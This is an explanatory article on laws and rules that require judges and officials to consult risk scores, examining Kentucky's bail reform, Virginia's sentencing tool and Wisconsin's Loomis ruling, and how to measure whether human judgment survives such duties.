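# When the law makes officials and doctors consult a risk score: what happens to human judgment

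## What a duty to consult a score requires, and how to tell whether judgment survives it

Judges, doctors, child protection workers, police officers and job-centre clerks often have to look at a computed risk score before they make a decision about someone. The score estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a child ending up in foster care. The person who signs the decision still makes it. A duty to consult is a requirement in a statute, court rule or agency policy that this person obtain or consider the score first.

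From July 2020, the guideline form that Pennsylvania judges receive before sentencing included a small text box. The box reads "Additional Information" if a points formula puts the defendant at low or high risk of a new conviction within three years of leaving prison. In those cases, the state's Sentencing Commission suggests that the judge order a background report before passing sentence. If the defendant falls in the middle, the box reads "NA". The judge never sees the points and may ignore the box. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges for *Ghosting the Machine*, and only two reported consulting the box regularly.

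The formula behind the box adds points for age, gender, criminal record and type of offence, giving a total between 0 and 18. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and a defendant over 49 gets none. Most scores in criminal justice are similarly simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found checklists and regressions nearly everywhere, and only one machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

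### Degrees of compulsion

The loosest arrangement makes a score available without requiring anyone to use it. Around 2020, courts in almost all of Ohio used a pretrial risk tool that no state legislation required. A stricter rule makes someone obtain the score. West Virginia's code requires the court to conduct a risk assessment within three days of a person's arrest and jailing, and that duty ends once the score is in the file. A still stricter rule requires the judge to consider the score. New Mexico's Supreme Court adopted a rule under which judges must consider the result of an approved tool but may not let it control their decisions, and an Alaska statute lists the score as one of twelve things a judge weighs before release. An outsider can rarely check whether a judge has considered the score, because this happens in the judge's head.

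The pressure grows when the score carries a recommendation, as the Pennsylvania box does, and grows further when departing from the recommendation takes extra work. The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), in the section titled *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release*, require a court to explain in the release document any release order that goes against a risk assessment's recommendation. The section requires no such explanation from a court that follows the recommendation. The pressure is greatest when the person needs someone else's permission to depart from it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a call with one of the highest scores. A recommendation of that kind is a default, because it takes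 effect unless someone takes a further step to change it.

Each of these rules partly determines how much effort, scrutiny, blame or legal exposure a person faces for overriding the score. The rule's wording sets the effort but not the blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may follow a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later proves correct. Officials can have this fear even when their duty is weak.

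Legislatures, courts and agencies all impose such duties, and often more than one of them shapes the same tool. In Pennsylvania, a 2010 law ordered the Sentencing Commission to develop a risk instrument. The Commission worked on it for most of a decade and heard more than 100 public testimonies, which were overwhelmingly hostile. The Commission, not the legislature, decided that judges would see two words in a box. Who makes such a decision matters in practice because an agency can usually rewrite its own policy faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

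Sometimes a legal duty leads doctors to see a risk score that no public authority has ordered. Many US states require doctors to check a patient's record of controlled drugs before prescribing an opioid. If the company that runs the database puts its own risk score on the same screen, doctors see the score when they open the record, although the law may never mention it.

### Prediction and recommendation

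The score is a prediction, while a recommendation is an action that the system or the law attaches to it, such as "release" or "investigate". Somebody has to choose the cut-off that triggers the action. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a defendant with a 35% chance of rearrest should count as high risk, and whether the cut-off should be lower for violent crimes. Statistics cannot settle these questions, because a lower cut-off labels more harmless people as dangerous, a higher one misses more people who will go on to offend, and choosing between those errors is a value judgment.

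Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, places decision systems on a spectrum: no computed information, a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that decides the outcome without a human. Studies of how algorithms affect human decisions usually don't distinguish a prediction alone from a prediction with a recommendation. Albright separated the two using Kentucky's bail law, which added recommendations to risk levels that judges could already see, and found that the recommendations themselves changed decisions.

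Albright's preferred explanation is that recommendations shift blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who is then arrested again, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. A prediction alone shifts much less of it. Albright also cites Hausman's work on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed solely to the removal of the recommendations.

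Pennsylvania did the opposite and gave judges a recommendation without the prediction. An earlier design showed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's, but the Commission dropped both after public criticism. The same recommendation now covers both low and high risk, so a judge cannot tell from it which one applies. One judge told Pruss that colleagues might still read it as a warning of danger, because they know the instrument is called a risk tool.

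### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and symbolic compliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm and neglects the evidence against it. A hotline worker who passes over a worrying call because the score is low would be making an error of omission.

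*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, produced both. Participants prescribed drugs using software that gives alerts about prescribing errors. Correct software cut their errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software. They also acted on false alerts.

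Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People discount a system's output, especially after they have seen it err. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias comes largely from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a careful person could find the right answer. Research on aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster makes mistakes. Most of the scores that officials must consult are forecasts of this kind, which is a reason to expect aversion at least as often as excessive trust. The evidence on judges tends to support this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overrides, at most modest effects on decisions and no sign of over-reliance, though nearly all of their material is American.

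Neither tendency describes Pennsylvania very well. A narrow majority of the judges Pruss interviewed supported using risk scores somewhere in the criminal process, and one self-described cheerleader for such tools preferred the more detailed one the county already had. But the judges had no use for the tool they were required to consult, because it was meant to change how often they ordered background reports and none of them wanted to change that. Several did not know where on the form to look, and one telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to ask whether the tool existed. Even the two who read the score regularly could not recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report.

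In this last pattern, symbolic compliance, a person goes through the required consultation without letting it affect the decision. This is hard to detect from outside. In Pennsylvania, the recommendation appears on the form automatically, so the file looks the same whether or not anyone has read it. Pruss's sample is small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part. She argues that those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, and the Commission's own data show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

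### Why agreement with the score is a poor measure

The adherence rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation, is easy to calculate for any of these systems, but it can't distinguish deference from agreement. Deference means following a score because it is the score, when one's own reading of the case would have led to a different decision, and the adherence rate doesn't show what that reading was. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes police in Durham, England, who frequently followed a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers who had read each file closely and agreed with the tool would have left the same record.

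Human oversight is a person's real ability to notice a wrong output and change the decision. Suppose 10 of 100 scores are wrong. Official A overrides five scores, all of them wrong. Official B overrides 20 at random, which on average means two wrong scores and 18 correct ones.

| | Wrong scores overridden (of 10) | Correct scores overridden (of 90) | Adherence rate | Share of wrong minus share of correct |
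|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Official B | 2 | 18 | 80% | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

Only A is overseeing the score, even though B departs from it more often. The last column measures oversight better than the adherence rate does. It is the share of wrong scores that the person overrides minus the share of correct scores that the person overrides. Someone who accepts every score gets 0, as does someone who rejects every score. Someone who overrides every wrong score and no correct ones gets 1. A negative value means that the person overrides correct scores at a higher rate than wrong ones.

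The idea comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to separate skill at spotting errors from a general readiness to object. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead measures how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice, counting only cases where person and machine disagreed at the start. In those cases, subtracting the second rate from the first gives the same number as subtracting override rates. Leaving out cases of initial agreement improves the measure, but it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the score, and courts and agencies seldom keep one.

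The measure shows whether a person can tell good scores from bad, but when wrong scores are rare, it is a poor guide to whether the overrides do more good than harm. An official who overrides eight of the 10 wrong scores and 27 of the 90 correct ones gets 0.5, the same as Official A, but leaves 29 cases wrong, while A leaves five.

Official B has real counterparts among bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the results of each judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. Another 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it lacked. The strong and weak judges overrode it at similar rates, so adherence rates would not have distinguished them. Adherence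 can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, reports that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and then returned to normal, with little change in how many defendants missed court or were arrested again.

Computing the better measure requires knowing which scores were wrong, and in ordinary practice nobody knows that. A single outcome rarely shows whether a score was wrong. If a defendant with a 10% risk is arrested again, the score may still have been sound, since one in ten such people is expected to be. Many cases have no outcome at all, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Even when a score is correct, overriding it is not always a mistake, because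 a sentencing judge also weighs retribution and deterrence, and a hotline worker knows what the caller said and whether the family has just been through an investigation.

Researchers have found partial ways round this. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If a strict and a lenient judge see similar defendants, the behaviour of those the lenient judge releases suggests what the strict judge's detainees would have done. In Allegheny County, a software fault caused staff to see some miscalculated scores, which researchers could later identify. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) analysed a trial that randomised which cases came with a recommendation. Its method can show whether the recommendations improved judges' decisions, but not which scores were wrong. The most direct approach is to have people oversee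 a system for a while and count the errors they catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such tests with checklists as a way to enforce the EU AI Act's oversight rule. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. The tests provide better evidence, but they are expensive, and results from one workplace may not apply to another.

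A duty to consult can lead to deference, disregard or selective correction. Under deference, people override almost no scores, right or wrong, so the measure is near 0 and adherence is close to 100%. Under selective correction, they override wrong scores clearly more often than correct ones. Disregard, whether from aversion or symbolic compliance, is harder to identify. An official who never looks at the score but judges well will still get a positive value, because they will disagree with wrong scores more often than with correct ones. Telling disregard from correction therefore requires a second comparison, between people's decisions before and after the score arrived. In Pennsylvania, the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change.

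## Kentucky: a law that told judges to consider a bail score

Unlike Pennsylvania's judges, Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when they were given a recommendation. In June 2011, a state law known as House Bill 463 introduced a recommendation that judges release most arrested people without requiring money, and over the following months they did so far more often. Officers kept calculating the risk score behind the recommendation as they had before.

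The law was mainly a response to full prisons. *Public Safety and Offender Accountability Act (HB 463)*, a summary of the reform, reports that Kentucky's inmate population grew 45% between 2000 and 2010, compared with 13% for US state prisons as a whole. The bill ran to about 150 pages and also changed drug sentencing, parole and arrests. The final votes were 96 to 1 in the House and 38 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's record of *House Bill 463*.

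### From the jail to the judge's phone

Kentucky had been scoring defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, the regional central bank where the economist Alex Albright works. The version in use in 2011 was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which the state's pretrial services agency had built by fitting a regression to its own records. According to Albright, after the police brought someone to jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviewed the person and added up the points. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, by far the most of any item. Earlier misdemeanour convictions added two, and having no verified means of support added one. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

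A defendant with a pending case (seven points), a past missed court date (two), misdemeanour convictions (two) and a history of drug abuse (two) scores 13, which is moderate. If the officer cannot verify that the defendant has a job or other means of support, the score rises to 14 and the label changes to high.

Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer telephoned a judge. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. The officer described the defendant and the alleged incident, and could mention the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge decided within a few minutes.

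House Bill 463 added to this call a recommendation that the judge release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who wanted money from a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. This mattered to defendants because Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so people who could not raise the money could not pay a company to post it for them.

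The state recommended lenient bail for far more people than judges had been giving it to. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but only 32% had been getting lenient bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. The state recommended it for every score below 14, so its recommendations were very different even though the predictions were the same.

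### What the statute required

The legal text is less clear than this procedure suggests. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the bail section that the bill added to the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a court "shall" release a defendant who poses a low or moderate risk of fleeing, missing court or endangering others. The defendant is released on a promise to return, or on a bond that is paid only if the defendant breaks its terms. "Shall" is stronger than a recommendation, but the section never mentions the risk assessment and leaves the finding about risk to the court. The officers' levels happened to use the same words, low and moderate, and in practice a low or moderate level from the checklist became a recommendation to release. Under the wording of the section, a judge who answered "flight risk" was making a finding that the legislature had left to judges.

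The section also does not require judges to give a reason for setting money bail. Defendants earned a credit of $100 towards their bail for each day in jail, and a court had to explain in writing only if it refused to release someone under this scheme. New Jersey's rule requires considerably more of a judge who disagrees.

Another part of the bill, section 27A.096 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), does refer to the assessments. It required the state's Supreme Court to write guidelines for defendants assessed as moderate or high risk, and judges to consider those guidelines when setting the terms of pretrial supervision. An explicit duty to consider the score itself was added to the bail section 13 months later, on 12 July 2012. Under the amended text in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, the court "shall consider the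 pretrial risk assessment" along with other factors. The sentence was still in force when a bill drafted for the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) proposed deleting it.

In a commentary published the week after the law took effect, the public defender Preston (2011) warned that courts that did not change their detention practices would be either violating the new provisions or bending them to fit old habits, and urged colleagues to appeal often. An appeal was the main legal consequence a judge could face for an override, and a defence lawyer had to bring it.

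### The early rise and how it faded

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson was the first to study the reform's effects, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Stevenson used an interrupted time series, which compares an outcome after a change with its trend beforehand. The rate of release without money bail departed from its trend at first, rising by 13 percentage points according to The Intercept (2020). The increase shrank in the years up to 2016, and Stevenson told the outlet that judges were returning to their earlier habits.

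*Disparate Justice*, a later report by the research group KyPolicy, found that judges set money bail in nearly 60% of Kentucky cases, which leaves a little over 40% without it. In Albright's data, the share without money bail was 32% before the law and, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, close to half after it. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different cases, but it is consistent with judges partly returning to their old pattern.

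Despite the early rise, the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, according to a 2018 American Constitution Society brief by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, which also covers Virginia's sentencing score. This is compatible with a large fall in money bail, because dropping the requirement to pay frees only people who could not have paid. Those who would have paid go home in either case.

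The brief also reports that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, so a statewide average describes few of them well. The average also cannot show how much of the fading came from judges' habits alone, because Kentucky replaced the checklist in July 2013 with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, developed by a private foundation.

### Albright's two comparisons

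Albright's study stops just before that replacement. It covers about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, although the main regression lists 142,466. The checklist and its cut-offs did not change during that period. Albright left out the many minor offences for which House Bill 463 also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that would have changed the mix of people in jail.

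One comparison, a difference-in-differences, takes the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, and subtracts the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group got lenient bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 points more than the high-risk group's, an increase of roughly 50%. The high-risk group showed no similar jump. The estimates range from 10 to 15 points across the scores in Albright's March 2024 version, and from 10 to 20 in the April 2025 version.

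This method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Less than 12 weeks of data from before the law support that assumption, because the scoring rules had changed on 18 March. But the jump is large and comes right when the law took effect, so a coincidental drift between the groups is an unlikely explanation.

The other comparison covers only defendants who scored near the cut-off of 14. After the law, a score of 13 came with a recommendation for lenient bail and a score of 14 did not, although the two meant nearly the same risk. Defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, since the label also changes from moderate to high at 14 and defendants just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Both were already true before the law, when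 the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who got lenient bail.

If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 47% among the defendants the recommendation covered, judges still overrode it in about half of those cases. Albright measures judges' decisions but not defendants' later behavior, so the study cannot distinguish overrides that corrected a wrong score from those that followed habit.

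The defendants who benefited were disproportionately white. In the March 2024 version of Albright's paper, Albright compared Black and white defendants with identical scores and found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail more for white defendants. Most of the difference arose because judges who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Stevenson had also found that uneven responses across the state could widen racial gaps. The April 2025 version drops the analysis of race.

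A gap of this kind can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges raise the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. Another county has 500 of each, and its judges raise the rate by 5 points for both groups. Across the two counties, the rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants.

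### A judge's two costs

Albright explains the rise with a simple model of what a bail decision costs the judge. Money bail keeps some defendants in jail, and the judge bears some cost for each person detained. Lenient bail keeps nobody in jail, but if the defendant is rearrested or misses court, the judge's decision looks like a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *p* the chance of misconduct under lenient bail. Let *D* be the judge's cost of a detention and *M* the judge's cost of a visible mistake. The judge sets money bail when

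*q* × *D* < *p* × *M*

Albright writes the same rule as a comparison of two ratios, *D*/*M* < *p*/*q*. In the model, a judge faces no penalty when a defendant posts money bail, leaves jail and then commits a crime, because the judge's strictness looks justified in hindsight.

A recommendation could affect this rule by changing *p*, the judge's estimate of the risk. But the Kentucky recommendation followed mechanically from the risk level, so a judge who already knew the level learned nothing about the defendant from it. The recommendation could still lower *M* by shifting part of the blame for a bad release to the legislature.

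To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, let *q* be 0.5 and *D* be 4, so that money bail always gives the judge a loss of 2. Let the loss from a visible mistake be 20 without a recommendation and 10 with one.

| Risk of misconduct | Cost of money bail | Cost of lenient bail, no recommendation | Decision | Cost of lenient bail, with recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 | Lenient | 0.5 | Lenient |
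| 15% | 2 | 3 | Money bail | 1.5 | Lenient |
| 25% | 2 | 5 | Money bail | 2.5 | Money bail |

The judge's estimate of the middle defendant's risk stays at 15%, but the decision changes because the recommendation raises the break-even risk from 10% to 20%. Only defendants whose estimated risk falls between those two figures get a different decision.

After House Bill 463, judges set lenient bail more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the rate for high-risk defendants stayed the same. This is the pattern we would expect if recommendations work by reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, the law should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels.

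### Did judges already have the scores?

This argument holds only if judges knew the risk levels before June 2011. The March 2024 version assumes they did. The April 2025 version says that discussing the level was optional for officers and judges before the law and a compulsory part of their call afterward. If so, some judges may have started hearing a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, and the 50% increase would combine the effects of both.

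Albright's main check uses the lower cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6. The label changes there from low to moderate, but the recommendation stays the same, so any gap in decisions mostly reflects judges reacting to the label. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who heard the label reacted to it equally in both periods, judges must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

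Some of the 6.2 points at the upper cut-off could come from the remaining 20% of cases. Before the law, the label and the difference in felony convictions together produced a gap of 6.5 points there. Even if the label caused all of that gap, its full effect could be at most 6.5 divided by 0.8, or 8.1 points. The remaining cases could account for a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. Subtracting this from 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

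The correction is sensible, but it depends heavily on the 80% figure, which is the ratio of two estimates, one of them from the short period before the law. If judges had used the levels in only about 51% of cases, the lower bound would fall to zero. That bound is deliberately pessimistic, because it attributes none of the old gap to felony convictions. Judges may also have used the levels in nearly every case, since the two gaps at the lower cut-off are statistically indistinguishable.

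In a separate check, Albright avoids the problem by looking at defendants whose low risk was obvious. They were charged with misdemeanours, had a score of zero, and had no criminal record or pending case. These cases were about 7% of the total. Judges had given lenient bail in 66% of them before the law, and the share rose by about 15 points afterwards. The label "low" would hardly have surprised the judges, so the rise is hard to explain by anything they learned about the defendants.

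The statute's wording may also support Albright's argument. The bail section did not require judges to consider the assessment until July 2012. Judges might have had this duty earlier under the Supreme Court's guidelines or the pretrial agency's procedures, and Albright treats it as starting with the 2011 law. But if judges were free to disregard the score for another year, a duty to consider it cannot explain a jump in June 2011. Albright does not examine the 2012 amendment separately. A second jump in July 2012 would have suggested that requiring judges to consult the score had an effect of its own.

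Albright's estimate of the increase for defendants near the cut-off has shrunk across versions of the paper, from 50% in March 2024 to 40% in November 2024 and 30% to 40% in April 2025. The latest range is the most reliable because it accounts for judges who had not used the scores before. There is no equivalent correction for the 15-point rise across all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

### Reputational cover and other explanations

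New information, then, accounts for little of the change. Albright still prefers the explanation that judges gained reputational cover, because blame for a decision could shift away from them. This blame is public and political, since judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings. Albright cites two examples from elsewhere. In New York City, after a change in the bail law, judges announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Angelova and colleagues' finding that bail judges' decisions shifted before elections also suggests that judges think about how a decision will look.

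None of this shows that cover from blame influenced judges in Kentucky. Albright's test compares the theory that recommendations inform judges with the theory that they change the consequences of a decision for the judge. The results count against the first theory, but several mechanisms other than cover would produce the same data. The most obvious is obedience. The statute said that courts "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants, and a judge may follow a statute simply because it is the law. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature considered normal, or found it awkward to give even a two-word reason for departing from it.

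One result fits obedience at least as well as cover from blame. Lenient bail rose by 14.8 points for defendants with a score of zero and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13, though fear of blame should matter least for the zero-score group, who seldom reoffend or miss court. The model is consistent with this pattern if many zero-score cases were close to the judge's break-even point, but it does not predict it. Albright's wording has also become more cautious. She wrote of reputational cover in the 2024 abstracts and of reduced liability in the April 2025 one, but in an undated abstract she mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

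Neither explanation easily accounts for the fading that Stevenson found. The legislature's recommendation gave judges as much cover in 2016 as in 2011, and their duty to obey the statute had not weakened. If anything, the 2012 amendment had strengthened it. An override still took only a few words on the telephone. Judges may have learned over time that nobody challenged those words, or a released defendant's crime may have reminded them that a recommendation offers limited protection.

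## Virginia and Wisconsin: scores that judges receive but may disregard

Judges in Virginia and Wisconsin receive risk scores that they can disregard without explaining why. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation to release someone, though two words by telephone were enough.

### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994, and people convicted of violent crimes began to serve much longer terms. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, the state adopted a risk tool to make room for them by imprisoning fewer nonviolent offenders. The legislature asked a new Sentencing Commission to study whether a tool could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders headed for jail or prison. The Commission introduced its Nonviolent Risk Assessment statewide in July 2002.

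Virginia law requires sentencing guidelines worksheets in nearly all felony cases, and the risk assessment is part of them. A probation officer or prosecutor fills them in. The judge must announce in court that they have been reviewed, and then signs them, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The risk assessment applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent conviction and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. It is a checklist of weighted items, including age, gender and criminal record. If the total falls below a cut-off, the officer ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. The alternative can be probation or treatment, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

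Judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. If the box for an alternative is ticked, both the alternative and the usual term comply with the guidelines. The box therefore makes it easier to impose a lighter sentence, which the judge would otherwise have to justify in writing, but it does not make it harder to impose a severe one.

This also makes the state's official adherence figure misleading. In the year to June 2025, the Commission received assessments for 4,225 people, 49% of whom were recommended for an alternative. Judges followed that recommendation in 49.3% of cases. Yet the Commission reports that judges concurred with the guidelines in 88.4% of all assessed cases, because it counts both following and disregarding the recommendation as concurrence. Since 2009, the legislature has formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding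 whether to reappoint them, but a judge who disregards every recommendation for an alternative can still be recorded as fully compliant.

### More diversion for some, more prison for others

Stevenson and Doleac, who also wrote the brief on Kentucky, published the most detailed evaluation of the tool, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). They found that judges changed their sentences in response to the assessment, but that it produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

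An earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), reports that defendants who scored just below the cut-off, and so had a ticked box, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it. Their sentences were about 23% shorter. Overall, judges followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative. Prosecutors effectively made some of these choices, since most felony cases end in a guilty plea and the two sides often agree the sentence in advance. Officials completed the assessment for only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible. Commission staff told the researchers that officials were more likely to skip it when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence.

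If judges were sparing some low-risk people from prison, incarceration should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the tool was introduced. In one estimate from their online appendix (2023), the incarceration rate rose by 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.9, which makes a fall of more than about 1 point unlikely. Reconvictions within three years rose by 0.8 points, also too little to distinguish from no change.

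The likely reason is that judges became harsher towards people without a ticked box. In the 2019 version, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The guidelines range for high scorers had not changed, and judges still had to give written reasons to go below it. Judges or prosecutors apparently read the empty box as a warning, although the Commission had designed the tool only to divert people from prison. In Kentucky, by contrast, bail decisions for high-risk defendants barely changed when other defendants gained a recommendation.

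Tulane University (2024) reported a more favourable result from another study, which covered more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes and 11% for fraud. The two studies are compatible, because a tool can help the people it recommends for leniency while others fare worse by about as much.

Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders. A high score extends the top of the guidelines range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so a judge can impose a much longer sentence without giving written reasons. A low score changes nothing. The tool could only be expected to lengthen sentences, but the 2019 version found that sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protects them if a lenient sentence is later criticized. Albright suspected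 that scores gave judges similar protection in Kentucky. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on nonviolent offenders because sex offenders made up only 3% of the sample.

### Why the tool did not reduce reoffending

Moving prison places from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime if the score separates the two groups better than judges already did. Virginia's score separates them poorly. If we pick at random one person who was reconvicted and one who was not, the reconvicted person has the higher score 57.9% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with more information about each defendant, and it reached only 59.1%, so the checklist's simplicity is not the main problem. The tool covers a narrow group of fairly similar offenders, and it is hard to predict which of them will reoffend.

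Judges also resisted treating youth as a reason for harsher sentences, although it was one of the strongest predictors. The original tool added 13 points for being under 30, compared with nine for having been incarcerated as an adult five or more times. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and so less to blame. According to the online appendix, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, guidelines recommendation and judge.

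The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, according to the 2019 version. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. By departing from the recommendations, judges prevented most of this increase but gave up some of the crime reduction that the tool was supposed to bring.

The overrides were not necessarily wise, because the discretion that let judges be lenient to young defendants also left room for unequal treatment by race. In the same comparison in the appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommendation and judge. The comparison cannot account for everything a judge knew about a case, but it is hard to name a legitimate sentencing aim that would explain the gap.

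Stevenson and Doleac's simulations show that full adherence would also have had the benefit of reducing incarceration. In the most lenient simulation, where every low-risk defendant avoids jail and prison, the incarceration rate falls by about 19 percentage points.

### Judges who barely knew the tool

Some judges may have disregarded the score because they didn't know the tool well, rather than because of a theory of punishment. *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan's study of how Virginia's judges used the assessment, found that 46% of qualifying offenders in 2016 were low risk and so eligible for an alternative sentence. In a survey of the state's judges, only 29% were "very familiar" with the tool, although it had been part of the sentencing worksheets for well over a decade by then, according to *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*, an article in San Quentin News, a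 newspaper produced at a California prison.

The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, reports that some judges had received no training in using the tool and some did not use the scores at all. Others said they had no diversion programmes to send people to. A judge without that option may jail a defendant despite agreeing that the defendant is low risk, so the override does not show whether the judge trusted the score. Research by Garrett and colleagues, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, supports this explanation, since judges seemed more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties where an alternative such as mental health treatment was available.

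### Wisconsin's written warnings

Wisconsin's highest court addressed a different concern, that judges would trust a score too much. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in it. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose maker keeps the formula secret. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The trial judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

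In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge a COMPAS score without knowing how it was calculated. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor. A judge who considers a score must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. A judge who ignores the score does not have to explain why, whereas Virginia judges write reasons when they leave the guidelines range.

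The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning, which makes five points:

- The maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
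- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population.
- The corrections department was meant to use the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

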